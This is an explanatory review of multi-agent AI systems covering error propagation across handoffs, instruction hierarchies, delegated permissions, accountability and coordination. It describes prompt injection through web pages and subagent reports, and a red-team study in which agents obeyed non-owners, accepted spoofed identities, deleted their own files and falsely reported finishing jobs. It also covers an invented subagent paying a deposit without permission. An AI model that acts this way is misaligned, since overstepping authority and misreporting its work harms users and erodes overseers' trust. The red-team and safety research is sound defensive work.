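For a 95% guarantee, η is 0.05. The margin grows with the square root of the number of calls, so quadrupling the calls only doubles the margin.

Each call adds at most 1 to the total error, so the total could never have grown exponentially, even without the result that the paper presents as ruling this out. The theorem also assumes that an error's influence fades, which excludes the case that worries people most, in which every later step treats an invented £60 as a fact. The theorem is useful for an agent whose mistakes do fade. The data suggest that the error rate of these small models stayed steady for up to 60 calls when their tools returned fixed, stored answers.

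Fan and colleagues recommend returning to an authoritative source about every nine steps. This interval comes from assuming that influence shrinks to 70% of its previous level at each step, which leaves about 4% after nine (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). Checking the source is good advice, but the right interval depends on how long mistakes last in practice. The paper's reported 80% reduction in distortion came from giving similarity of meaning more weight in the score, and the agents did not make fewer factual mistakes.

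### Twelve facts through six handoffs

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) directly measures how much information survives a relay chain. Each brief contained twelve invented facts about a job such as a software migration, including who owned it, its deadline and what the team must not do. One agent rewrote the brief in one of five formats, the next did the same from that message alone, and so on for six handoffs. A strong model then answered twelve questions using only the message, and a program compared its answers with the original facts.

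When a strong model, DeepSeek-V4-flash, also wrote the messages, at least 97.3% of the facts survived six handoffs in every format. One format, a plain list of names and values, lost 2.7% of the facts at the first handoff. The compounding formula predicts a 15.1% loss over six such handoffs, but the actual loss stayed at about 2.7% because the facts that survived the first rewriting also survived the rest.

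When each agent also had to say which item was most urgent and why, it wrote 24% to 53% more tokens, but the share of facts that survived changed by less than two percentage points. Zeng tested this only with the strong model.

Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, did much worse, keeping between 61% and 82% of the facts after six handoffs, depending on the format. The table uses a second measure from the same test, the share of facts whose original wording was still in the message.

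| Format | After one handoff | After six handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, with an instruction to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly | 94.7% | 81.5% |
| JSON, a schema with six fixed fields | 84.2% | 80.0% |
| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% |
| Lines of subject, relation and object | 83.0% | 64.5% |
| List of names and values | 72.5% | 59.3% |

The small model had difficulty sorting prose into the schema's fields, so JSON lost many facts at the start. After that, it lost only about 1% of the remaining facts per handoff, compared with about 4% for free prose. Zeng attributes this to the fixed fields, which give the next agent a place to copy each fact. The model may also have seen a lot of JSON in training, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

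These results partly support both sides of the argument about formats. A schema helps preserve facts over a long chain of weak models, but over six handoffs one clear sentence of instructions did at least as well. With the strong model, that sentence matched the schema's accuracy with messages 26% shorter. Zeng estimates that JSON would overtake the instructed prose after nine or ten handoffs through the weak model, but this extrapolates beyond the range tested. The two models also differ in family, size and how they were run, so their results can't show which difference mattered.

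### Why a schema preserves mistakes too

Zeng then inserted an error into the small model's chains. After the third handoff, a program replaced the job owner's name with another plausible name, for example "Felix Okafor" with "Hassan Petrov". Three handoffs later, the wrong name was still there in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. In matching chains without the error, the right name was still there in 86% to 100%.

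The agents treated the two names alike because nothing in the message distinguished them and both were valid entries for an "owner" field. Having a fixed place to copy a name from preserves a wrong name as well as a correct one. The error survived least often in the list of names and values, but that format also lost the most facts overall, so agents probably dropped the error through carelessness more often than they corrected it.

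Engineers who send data over noisy lines add redundancy, extra information that lets the receiver detect and repair damage. Zeng's briefs had no redundancy for the owner's name, so an agent could not correct the error from the message alone. If a brief gave a price per person, a number of guests and a total, an agent could check the total by multiplying the other two. The orchestrator could have added useful redundancy by attaching Nadia's original sentence to the brief, which would have let the subagent compare "up to £60" with "not too expensive".

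The wrong name did no detectable harm to the other eleven facts, but none of them depended on it, so the test had little chance of producing a cascade of errors. A wrong budget can affect the choice of restaurant, the menu and the deposit, but nobody has yet run this test with such an error.

Zeng also told every agent to pass on the complete brief, and such instructions can determine the result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reviews 576 studies that use language models to simulate groups of people and finds that 50.6% of the prompts contained constraints that fixed the outcome in advance. It criticises telephone-game studies that only tell agents to paraphrase, because people combine what they hear with their own memories and beliefs. When its researchers repeated five well-known kinds of experiment under stricter rules, many of the reported group effects disappeared or reversed, including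 the decay of messages in the telephone game.

That criticism is aimed at claims about human society, which neither Zeng nor Ao and colleagues make, but it helps explain why their results differ so much. Zeng asked for faithful copies and got them from a strong model. Ao and colleagues asked for an analysis that left out the answer, so the next agents had little to work with. An orchestrator writing a brief falls between the two, because it selects, condenses and adds information. For ordinary briefs, 97.3% is therefore probably too high an estimate, and 22.5% far too low.

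### Agents that can check the evidence

Later agents do reduce some distortions when they have independent material. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) used 32 campaigns to recall elected officials in Taiwan in 2025. Chains of three agents judged whether each official should be removed, on a scale from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favour). Every agent read the same evidence from Wikipedia and the officials' Facebook pages. The first agent also read ten real social media comments, most of which favoured removal.

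The comments moved the first agent's opinion by 0.171 towards removal, compared with chains in which no agent saw them. The second agent's opinion moved by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078, so the effect shrank by 54% over two handoffs. When all three agents could read the comments, more of the shift remained.

Each agent appears to have pulled the inherited opinion towards its own reading of the evidence. Where the two differed, the receiver changed the opinion 42% of the time, and on average moved it about a quarter of the way back to the view it reached from the evidence alone. It made larger corrections when the disagreement was larger. The comments therefore had less influence, but the final opinion was not necessarily more accurate, since the question of whether to remove an official has no agreed answer. The third agent's opinion was still clearly affected, and chains of three are too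 short to tell whether the effect would disappear.

The content of the messages also mattered. An agent usually passed on its opinion, a level of confidence and a reason in free text. Later agents who received all three gave opinions 0.097 above the views they formed from the evidence alone. The difference was 0.067 when the message contained only the reason, and 0.021 when it contained only the opinion and confidence numbers. Most of the influence therefore came from the reason, even though it rarely repeated a claim from the comments. Hsu and colleagues can't tell whether the receiver responded to the argument, the tone or an opinion expressed in the wording.

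A form with no room for reasons would therefore have blocked much of this manipulation, but it would also have blocked good reasons from an agent that had noticed something important.

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) also found that hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported, decreased from the first agent to the last. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire, and gave every agent the original question and all earlier answers. A score from 0 to 1 measured how poorly reference facts supported the claims in each answer. In chains of three, the score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

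Part of that fall comes from the choice of models. The averages for each model match the averages for each position, so GPT-5.3 always went first in the main runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B last. The last agent's better score could just reflect a more cautious model. Jamshidi and colleagues also tried other orders. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished with scores of 0.326 and 0.338, lower than the 0.418 it averaged when it went first. Seeing earlier answers therefore seems to have helped, but by less than the fall in the main runs suggests.

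The answers also became slightly less accurate, with the accuracy score falling from 0.789 to 0.769. A look at individual claims explains how both scores could fall:

| What happened to a claim at the next agent | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The error stayed | 21.3% |
| The agent made it less wrong | 19.4% |
| The agent deleted it | 11.4% |
| The error got worse | 7.3% |
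| The agent spoiled or needlessly removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| The meaning changed in some other way | 1.6% |

An answer's hallucination score can improve just because the answer contains fewer claims. In this chain of agents, deletions and spoiled claims made up 15.2% of the changes, and the final answers were less accurate than a single agent's, which scored 0.792. The chain was therefore worse for someone who needs a complete answer.

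Jamshidi and colleagues also propose a version of the compounding formula, in which each agent preserves a share of the information equal to 1 minus its hallucination score. By this formula, the first and last agents alone would leave only 42% of the information (0.578 × 0.728). Accuracy fell by two percentage points, which seems too small a drop for such a loss, although accuracy is not the same as preserved information. The agents could see the original question, so they didn't depend on what the previous agent had kept.

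### Lying sources and scattered facts

An agent that receives several reports can compare them, even without access to the original facts. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 with an agent making ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take. It could not see the routes, so it relied on four scripted scouts, each reporting on part of the situation. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the liar would eventually contradict an honest scout.

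As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally performed more like a listener that knew which reports to ignore. An agent that carefully reads several sources can stop a lie that a relay chain would pass on, because each agent in a chain has only one source.

Anthropic's voting test showed the opposite weakness. Most groups failed to use facts that only one member held, even though the lone report that contradicted everyone else was the correct one. Research on human groups finds a similar pattern, in which people either don't mention what only they know or stop pressing the point once the others agree.

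Making agents more suspicious would help against the lying scout but make the vote worse. Agents need to know why a report differs from the others, which is easier when the report includes its sources. Disagreement alone is a poor reason to believe or reject a report. Good reasons include that the scout contradicted two others yesterday, or that the agent has read the survey of the property, and a provenance record could include both facts.

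### Identical agents make identical choices

Adding reviewers helps less if they all think alike. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, more than half chose either a program that renders images by tracing light or a compiler that can translate its own code. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

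The harm was clearer when agents shared a resource. The agents were asked to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They all began sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

Similarity between agents also makes checking less effective. Suppose that each of three reviewers misses 20% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of errors (0.2³) get past all three. If they are copies that always miss the same errors, 20% get past, because the second and third reviewers catch nothing the first missed. Real agents fall between these two cases, since different contexts lead them to notice different things. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its test groups did, though still less than people would.

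Hsu and colleagues saw a milder version of this. An agent repeated the previous agent's exact opinion 76% of the time when both ran on the same model, and 53% of the time when they ran on different ones. The injected shift still shrank in chains that used only one model, so fresh access to the evidence can help without a change of model.

### Adding correction to the formula

Most of the conflict between these studies disappears once the formula allows for repair as well as damage. Let w be the share of facts that are wrong or missing. At each handoff, agents damage a share e of the facts that are still right and repair a share c of those that are wrong:

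new w = (1 − c) × w + e × (1 − w)

With c at zero, this is the simple formula again. Otherwise, w moves towards a fixed level, whatever its starting point:

long-run level = e ÷ (e + c)

The table starts from a perfect message and keeps e at 3%.

| Errors repaired at each handoff | Wrong after 5 handoffs | Wrong after 10 | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 26.3% | 100% |
| 10% | 11.6% | 17.3% | 23.1% |
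| 30% | 7.9% | 8.9% | 9.1% |

The same chain can therefore make errors grow or shrink, depending on how accurate the first message is. If agents repair 30% of errors at each handoff, a perfect message gradually becomes about 9% wrong, while one that starts 40% wrong improves to about 13% wrong after five handoffs. Jamshidi and colleagues began with answers that had many unsupported claims, so later agents had many to repair. Zeng began with a perfect brief, which agents could only preserve or damage.

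The experiments also differ in how much damage later agents could repair. In the chains of Ao and colleagues, the first handoff did enormous damage, which later agents could not repair without the question. Zeng's strong model did almost no damage after the first handoff and the small model did more, but neither had any way to recognise a wrong name. Hsu and colleagues gave every agent the evidence, and the influence of the comments fell at each step.

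This version of the formula still treats all errors alike, so it overestimates how much chains of similar agents repair. Such agents fix the obvious mistakes first and leave the ones they tend to miss, so repair slows along the chain. The opinion shift in Taiwan followed this pattern, shrinking by 39% at the first handoff and 26% at the second, although two handoffs are too few to establish a trend.

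Attaching the original request to every message is probably the easiest way to improve a chain. It adds a few tokens, lets later agents correct errors, and would have exposed Nadia's £60 at the first handoff. An agent that rewrites a brief also needs an instruction to keep every fact, especially if a small model will read the result. An extra reviewer is worth adding if it has another source to check or runs on a different model.

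No study here has measured damage and repair separately in agents doing ordinary work, so these recommendations go beyond the evidence in that respect. An experiment could give current models realistic jobs in chains of up to ten agents and let them write briefs as they usually would. In half of the chains, agents would also receive the original request. The researchers would insert three kinds of error: a wrong name that nothing contradicts, a total that doesn't match its parts, and an invented limit, like the £60, that later decisions depend on. They would run each chain once with copies of one model and once with a mixture of models. Counting newly damaged facts and repaired errors at every handoff would give the rates of damage and repair, and show whether repair slows down as the easy mistakes run out.

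## Who may give instructions and who answers for the result

A copy of Nadia's original message would have helped her agents check the £60 budget, but it would not have settled whether permission to hold a table allowed the search subagent to pay an £80 deposit.

An agent has to work out from text who can give it orders and who can only make requests, because its principal's orders, another agent's message and a web page all reach it as tokens in the same context.

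### How a model mistakes data for an order

Most software can keep commands separate from data. For example, a restaurant's database can accept a fixed query with a blank for the customer's name, and it treats whatever the customer types there as a name, even text that looks like a command. Language models have no such blank. The software around a model marks which text came from the developer, the user or a tool, but the model has to learn in training to treat these parts differently, and it sometimes fails to do so.

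In prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction in a web page, email or document, and an agent that was only supposed to read the content follows the instruction. The attacker doesn't need a password, because the agent already has its user's access to files, email or money.

Handoffs can also hide where an instruction came from. Suppose a subagent finds an instruction planted on a stranger's website for groups to book the private room, and repeats it in its report as a recommendation. The orchestrator may then act on it as advice from its own subagent, even though it would have ignored the same instruction on the website.

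### Ranking the sources of instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to rank instructions by their source. The developer's system message came first, then the user's messages, the model's own earlier output and tool results. The model was meant to follow lower-ranked instructions if they were consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a customer could ask a car dealer's chatbot to speak Spanish but couldn't order it to sell a car for a dollar.

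The training used two kinds of example. For compatible instructions, the researchers split one request into pieces, placed them at different ranks and rewarded the model for answering as it would have answered the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. After this training, GPT-3.5 became 63% better at resisting attempts to extract its system message. It also became over 30% better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety rules), although the training included none. But it refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks.

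OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) extends this ranking into a "chain of command". Fixed "root" rules come first, followed by OpenAI's other instructions, the developer's, the user's and finally a set of weak defaults. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own messages have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction gives them some. For example, if a user asks an assistant to follow the security steps on a company's internal page, the page gains authority, but the assistant should still check with the user before following a step that turns off two-factor authentication.

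The 2025 edition also requires an agent and its user to share a clear understanding of the agent's "scope of autonomy", meaning what it may do. A scope can list the permitted tools, a maximum cost and a time at which the agent must stop. In one example, a user asks an assistant to book a business trip. The assistant proposes a total budget of $4,000 and asks the user to confirm it before booking anything. Nadia's assistant made the same kind of guess but never showed it to her. An agent needs authorisation to start subagents, and they must all work within the same scope and obey any later order to stop.

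OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the ranking is fundamentally unchanged, but OpenAI added a note instructing models not to get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden action. OpenAI also moved the rule about controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it.

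*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, under the new edition, models should also distinguish what a user said from what the models inferred. An inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. In one example, an agent that automatically pays bills asks before paying one whose bank details have changed. An assistant that followed these rules would have labelled the £60 as its own guess.

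In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. They include Anthropic itself, "operators" who build products on Claude, and users. Another AI agent can also be a principal, depending on its role in the conversation. When Claude directs subagents, it acts as their operator or user, and it treats what they send back as information rather than instructions.

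| Question | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| What authority does a web page or tool result have? | None, unless a higher-ranked instruction gives it some | None of its own; it is information |
| What authority does an orchestrator's brief have? | It depends on the role that the software assigns to the message | The authority of an operator or user |
| What limits does a subagent inherit? | The same scope as the agent that started it (2025 edition) | No formal scope; the general guidance on operators and users applies |

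OpenAI's answer to the second question leaves much to developers. Software outside the model assigns each message its role, so the same brief has a user's authority if it arrives as a user message but none if it arrives as a tool result.

Ordinary software can check limits in OpenAI's written scope, such as a maximum cost. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. Judgment may help a subagent whose brief is odd but breaks no rule, though it makes the subagent's behaviour harder to predict and audit. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

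Under either approach, a subagent cannot tell from a brief alone whether the orchestrator has gone beyond what the user wanted. Nadia's subagent would have accepted the £60 limit under both, because the limit came from the agent entitled to give the order.

### Twenty researchers test whom agents obey

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tried to make six agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, its own virtual computer, an email account and a memory that lasted between conversations. The agents could run any command on their computers and rewrite their own operating instructions. Owners and other people talked to them by email and on Discord, a chat service.

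One researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a fictional password secret. She later asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, and when she kept pressing, it suggested resetting its email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. It asked her to confirm, and she did. The reset cut off Ash's access to its mail, and Ash didn't properly verify that the password was gone.

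Agents usually do better when they ask before taking a drastic step. The agent Ash asked the person who wanted the reset, but only Ash's owner had the authority to approve it.

Several other failures concerned whom the agents obeyed. Agents carried out commands from people other than their owners and gave those people private information. In one case, a researcher changed a display name to match the owner's. The agent detected the trick in a channel where it could compare account numbers, but in a new private channel it accepted the false identity and deleted its own files on request. In another case, an agent agreed to follow rules in an online document that a non-owner could edit. The non-owner later added harmful instructions, and the agent shared the document with other agents.

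Better identity checks would not have prevented other failures, in which the agent served the right person badly. One agent kept replying to emails it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop. Other agents reported finishing jobs they hadn't finished.

The study doesn't show how often such failures happen, because the researchers were looking for any example of one. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which says that its agents aren't meant for several users and that strangers shouldn't have direct access to them. Still, agents that handle email or bookings will often hear from strangers. Shapira and colleagues write that "displayed identity should not be conflated with verified authority," and an agent that sees only a name on a message can't verify the sender's authority.

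### Proving who authorised an agent

Digital signatures can supply that verification. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues propose a system that extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". Nadia's assistant could use it to approach a restaurant like this:

1. Nadia logs in, and her identity provider issues a signed token confirming who she is.
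2. The assistant has a token of its own, which identifies it and describes what kind of system it is.
3. Nadia signs a third token, the delegation token, which refers to the other two. It states what the assistant may do for her and when the permission ends.
4. The assistant presents its credentials to the restaurant's booking agent.
5. Software on the restaurant's side checks that the signatures are genuine, that the permission is still valid and belongs to this assistant, and that the request falls within its limits.

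The final check needs no language model, so a persuasive message can't influence it. If Nadia's token permits bookings for Friday and payments of up to £50, the software will reject an £80 payment however the assistant words the request. The tokens also leave a record of whose permission the assistant used.

A valid credential doesn't prove that the user wants a particular action. If a planted instruction causes the assistant to book the wrong restaurant for £40, the booking will still pass every check. Someone also has to set the limits on what the assistant may do, and South and colleagues suggest that a system could translate permissions from ordinary language into rules that people can audit. But the system could misread "not too expensive" just as Nadia's assistant did, so she would need to see the rule before signing.

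Longer chains need a record of every agent involved. OAuth's 2020 token exchange standard already provides one, in which a token names the current actor and can list the earlier ones. Under the standard, however, services base their decisions on the user and the current actor, and treat the earlier actors only as information. The list is therefore more useful to an investigator than to a service that wants to reject a request because an agent earlier in the chain is untrustworthy.

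Standards for agents are still being developed. Engineers who used the A2A protocol found that it didn't carry the identity of the person making the request. NIST, the American standards agency, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and Shapira and colleagues list agent identity, authorisation and security among its priorities.

### Why permissions should narrow at each handoff

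Suppose Nadia lets her assistant read her messages, search for restaurants, hold a table, and pay up to £100 with her approval. If the assistant passes all of these permissions to its search subagent, an instruction planted on any restaurant's website could reach an agent with access to her messages and a means of payment.

The subagent only needs to search and ask about availability. If the assistant passes on just these permissions, the subagent has to send the deposit question back to the assistant. The assistant can't approve the payment alone either, so it has to ask Nadia before any money moves. The planted instruction might still lead to a bad recommendation, but the subagent couldn't spend her money or reveal her messages.

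The rule is that an agent should pass on only what it has and the next task needs:

receiver's permissions = sender's permissions ∩ permissions the task needs

The symbol ∩ means "only what appears in both". Under this rule, permissions can shrink or stay the same along a chain, but they can't grow. OpenAI's 2025 requirement that subagents stay within the same scope is weaker, because it stops permissions from growing but doesn't require them to shrink.

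Software can enforce the rule with macaroons, a kind of credential that Google researchers introduced in 2014. A service issues a permission with a code calculated from a secret key. Anyone who holds the credential can add a restriction by using the old code to calculate a new one:

code 1 = H(secret key, "book restaurants until Friday")

code 2 = H(code 1, "search only")

H is a function that is practically impossible to reverse. The assistant gives the subagent both statements and code 2, but keeps code 1 to itself. The subagent could add another restriction in the same way. To remove "search only", it would need code 1, which it can't work out from code 2. The service has the secret key, so it can recalculate both codes and check that code 2 matches the one it receives. An agent can add a restriction without anyone contacting Nadia or the service.

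When permissions are very narrow, the orchestrator has to predict what a subagent will need, and the subagent has to send a request back up the chain whenever that prediction is wrong. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could lead them to approve everything automatically, and the experiments on approval prompts suggest that this already happens. A sensible compromise is to give broad permission for cheap, reversible actions, such as searches, and to set strict limits on payments, deletions and the use of private information.

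### Delegating only what someone can check

Permissions limit the harm an agent can do, but they don't ensure it does the job. Tomašev and colleagues therefore treat delegation as a series of decisions that continues after the handoff. The delegator decides how to split the task, which agent should take each part, what it may do, how to monitor it and how to verify the result. If circumstances change or the agent performs badly, the delegator can reassign the work. The framework applies to both people and agents, whether they delegate the work or receive it.

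It has the delegator keep dividing a task until each part has a result that someone can check. "Find a nice restaurant" is too vague, but it could become "find restaurants with a table for eight at 7.30", "confirm a vegetarian main course" and "ask whether the restaurant plays music". Nadia's assistant would still have to know that music matters. Some tasks, such as writing a moving speech, may also lose something important when divided into testable parts.

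Checking becomes harder when the agent delegates again. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent verify the work of the agents it delegates to and sign a statement that it has done so. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, then A checks B's work and B's signed verification of C's work. This saves A from inspecting the whole chain, though A has to trust that B checked properly. They also propose tokens, built on credentials such as macaroons, that let each agent pass on only part of its authority.

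Tomašev and colleagues proposed the framework but did not test it as a working system. Its checks would also add too much overhead for many small jobs. Verifying, signing and monitoring make sense for a company's payroll, but when an agent is finding Nadia a table, they might take longer than the task itself.

### Controls beyond one organisation's reach

Much depends on whether a single organisation controls all the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, sort systems of agents into three tiers:

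| Tier | Who governs the agents | What this means for controls |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs all of them | It can set and enforce rules for the whole system |
| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment | Each depends on the others to follow the rules |
| Open environments | No central authority | Controls depend on public infrastructure and collective action |

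If one company runs Nadia's assistant and its subagents, it can narrow their permissions, require approval for payments and shut any of them down. If the assistant books through a marketplace, the marketplace could require every agent to prove its authority before accepting a deposit. The company could help write that rule but couldn't enforce it on restaurants by itself. On the open web, the company could refuse to deal with unidentified agents, but it couldn't make them identify themselves.

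According to Reid and colleagues, controls from the first tier still apply in the other tiers but are not enough there, because each tier adds new ways to fail. Where no existing body can deal with a risk, they describe the gap without recommending a policy. Many controls also depend on work that hasn't been done yet, such as better tests for groups of agents and standards for agent identity.

The report assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents, and it doesn't directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents, such as when two people's assistants arrange the sale of a second-hand bicycle. Neither person has a security team, so they would depend almost entirely on the companies that supply the assistants.

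### When the task succeeds but the agent oversteps

Suppose the restaurant is quiet, the food is good and the £80 comes off the bill. By most measures the task succeeded, but Nadia may still regret delegating it, because the subagent committed her money without permission and might do so again with a larger sum.

A test that records only whether an agent finished the job will miss this kind of regret. A better test would also record separately whether the agent stayed within its authority, much as AM-Bench separately scores whether an agent finishes a task and whether it keeps to the constraints.

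Counting both finished tasks and oversteps can change which agent a person should prefer. In this invented example, a finished task is worth £10 to the user, and each overstep does £50 worth of harm in lost money, trouble or lost trust.

| Agent | Finishes the task | Oversteps | Average value per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 95% | 10% | 0.95 × £10 − 0.10 × £50 = £4.50 |
| Careful | 80% | 1% | 0.80 × £10 − 0.01 × £50 = £7.50 |

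The careful agent is worth more to this user than the bold one, although it fails four times as often and so would rank lower on success rate. If overstepping cost only £10, the bold agent would be worth more, at £8.50 compared with £7.90 for the careful one.

The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec requires the model to keep to the agreed scope even when going further seems to be in the user's interest. This can be inconvenient, since a user who was about to ask for the extra step might have been glad for the agent to go ahead. But users don't have to wonder which of their limits an agent will treat as optional.

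### Can a model be responsible?

When an agent oversteps and causes harm, someone has to repay the money or repair the damage. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) argues that this can only be a person or a human institution. In this view, making a commitment means taking a place in a practice where others can challenge you, hold you to your word and penalise you for breaking it. Models produce sentences that look like commitments, but they have no place in that practice. People decide whether the sentences are correct, what to do with them and who has to answer for the consequences.

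Fenoglio's argument applies to models of any capability. Even a model that could describe its internal states perfectly would not be accountable for what it said. The argument concerns conversations between people and models, but the same reasoning covers messages between models. If neither agent can take on responsibility, neither can pass it to the other. The booking agent's offer to hold a table would then be the restaurant's commitment, and the subagent's acceptance would bind Nadia or the company behind her assistant, if it bound anyone.

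Fenoglio's claim that a model's output has practical standing only when people take it up is difficult to apply here, because the subagent accepted the deposit before any person had read the exchange. A defender could reply that people took it up in advance, when the restaurant decided to honour bookings made by software and Nadia gave her assistant access to her money. That seems right, but it makes responsibility depend on decisions that people made long before the event, perhaps without imagining it. Fenoglio also leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a position that carries responsibility.

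The argument rules out blaming the model but leaves open which person to blame. Nadia could blame the company that supplied her assistant, which could blame the developer of the underlying model, which could blame the restaurant for charging a deposit based only on what an agent said. Each contributed a little to the result, but none of them chose it. Tomašev and colleagues worry that long chains of delegation could create an accountability vacuum, because the person who first gave the order is so far from the agent that carries it out.

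They propose "liability firebreaks" to prevent this. At set points in the chain, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further along or stop and get fresh authority from a person. If Fenoglio is right, the agent can accept liability only on behalf of a company that would pay. That company would have a reason to check the agents it hired, and Nadia would know whom to ask for her £80. The drawback is that companies would charge for taking the risk, or would stop the work more often to ask a person for authority.

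### What the law says so far

Courts have been unwilling to treat software as legally responsible for what it does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave advice, whereas agents can also act.

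California has had a similar rule since January 2026. Under a statute known as AB 316, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. In a dispute like Nadia's, each company could therefore still blame the others, even though none could use the agent's autonomy as a defense.

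In a much larger case now under way, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July incident in which its agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports the state's allegation that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. *加州起诉 OpenAI* (郑, 2026) connects the case to long tasks, delegation to subagents and shared credentials, which can defeat security systems that rely on controlling permissions. When many agents share one credential, its use doesn't reveal which agent acted or who authorised the action. A signed permission for each agent would give a court that information, though the court would still have to decide what the company should have foreseen.

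## How agents acting for different people deal with one another

A signed permission could show that Nadia's subagent had no right to pay the deposit. It helps less when every agent stays within its authority but the people they act for want different things. Nadia wants a quiet, cheap table on Friday, the restaurant wants a full room, and other people's assistants may be trying to book the same table. Such agents can write to each other, but in most experiments so far that hasn't been enough to make them cooperate well.

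*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to achieve it because their actions are incompatible. In conflict, agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for one of them without being worse for the others. In collusion, agents cooperate in a way that nobody outside the group wants, usually because it harms outsiders.

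In one example of miscoordination, one copy of GPT-3.5 was trained on American rules for making way for an ambulance and another on Indian rules. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in only two. Conflict can arise when an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town and later cancels all but one. This suits its user, but if every assistant did it, the restaurants would look full and hardly anyone could book. An £80 deposit per table discourages this, since holding ten tables would tie up £800.

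Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating. They think conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents are also better at pursuing goals that clash with other people's.

### One agent for everyone or one each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent serving a whole group, which they call a coordinator, with teams in which each person had their own agent. They used 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-max. In each setting, people shared something that couldn't satisfy all of them:

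- **Research computing.** Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens that is too small for all their jobs.
- **Merge queue.** Four programmers want their changes in a release, but there isn't enough time to test them all.
- **Clinic.** Urgent patients need appointments in a full calendar, so their agents have to move routine ones.
- **Group orders.** Between 4 and 16 people order food or book a trip together, and one of them has a special request, such as ordering only a side dish.

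Separate agents did worse in all four. The table gives results for the first three. The figures for computing and the merge queue are shares of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one each |
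|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In group orders, the coordinator met the special request about twice as often as the teams did.

The agents in these teams could send each other messages. Without messages, the Opus 5 teams in research computing fell from 30% to 7%. In the clinic, however, Opus 5 agents did better without messages, at 81.0% compared with 69.5% on the runs that teams with and without messages both completed. They could still read shared patient notes and the calendar, where they may have found most of the information they needed.

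The gap was also wider when patients gave the facts over several calls. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol teams succeeded 92.8% of the time and the coordinator 96.8%. When the facts came in over two to five calls, the teams succeeded 56.9% of the time and the coordinator 92.6%.

### Stalled agents and unread messages

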